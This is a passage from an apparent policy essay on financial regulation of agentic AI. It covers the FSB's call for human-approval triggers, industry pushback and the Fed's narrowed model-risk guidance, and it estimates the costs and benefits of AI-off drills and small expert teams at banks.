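In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) advised firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". Approval triggers focus people's attention on the riskiest decisions, but whoever receives a request still needs the skill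 to judge it.

In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, asked the FSB to keep its approach flexible and proportionate, and not to turn its examples into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). This makes sense for minor uses, since a drill with the AI switched off would waste money for a tool that summarises documents. A regulator could address much of the objection by requiring drills only for core economic functions.

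US regulators have narrowed one of their main sets of guidance, on model risk, so that it no longer applies to generative or agentic AI (Bowman, 2026). In her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says she expects other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these systems.

### Whether existing tools are enough

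Cecchetti and colleagues advise refining financial regulation rather than overhauling it completely. They give a qualified "yes" to the question of whether existing tools can manage the systemic risks from AI. They would recalibrate the capital and liquid assets that banks must hold, strengthen circuit breakers, and adapt central bank lending to faster crises. They also warn that regulating too early could hold back useful innovation.

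This advice is reasonable for risks that work through familiar channels. A bank with more cash can survive a run for longer, whether people or AI agents withdraw the deposits. But Danielsson and Uthemann warn that current liquidity rules may give less protection than expected, because they are based on slower withdrawals than might occur with AI in control. Most of the tools limit losses or provide time but don't preserve anyone's ability to use that time well.

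Cecchetti and colleagues based their view on developments up to autumn 2025 and acknowledge that further changes in AI could require an entirely new approach. AI has advanced considerably since then, but surveys still find few AI agents acting freely in core functions.

### What spare human capacity is worth

Whether spare capacity is worth its cost depends on how much it would shorten crises, which nobody has measured. A rough calculation shows how effective it would need to be.

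In an economy of £3 trillion, a crisis that costs 5% of a year's output does £150 billion of damage. With one crisis every 43 years, the average cost is about £3.5 billion a year. If 50 important firms and authorities each spent £3 million a year on drills and small expert teams, the total of £150 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the cost of crises by about 4.3%. If dependence on AI mattered in only one crisis in five, the drills and teams would have to reduce the cost of those crises by about 21%.

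That target is hard to meet if the crisis comes from years of bad lending, which no team can undo in an afternoon. It is more plausible if a few hours determine whether firms can pay workers and suppliers. The teams would also be useful in ordinary outages, which the calculation doesn't include.

Keeping enough people to do everything by hand is much harder to justify. In the earlier lending example, it would have cost ten banks £144 million a year for just one function. Small teams for urgent work and simple substitutes such as offline card payments would probably protect more of the economy for the same money.

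Banks may still choose not to pay, because much of the benefit goes to others. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require extra capital from a bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently. A supervisor could apply this to a bank that fails an AI-off drill. If the bank had to hold an extra £500 million of capital, and capital cost it 5% a year more than borrowing, the penalty would be £25 million a year until it passed, so a £3 million team would be cheaper.
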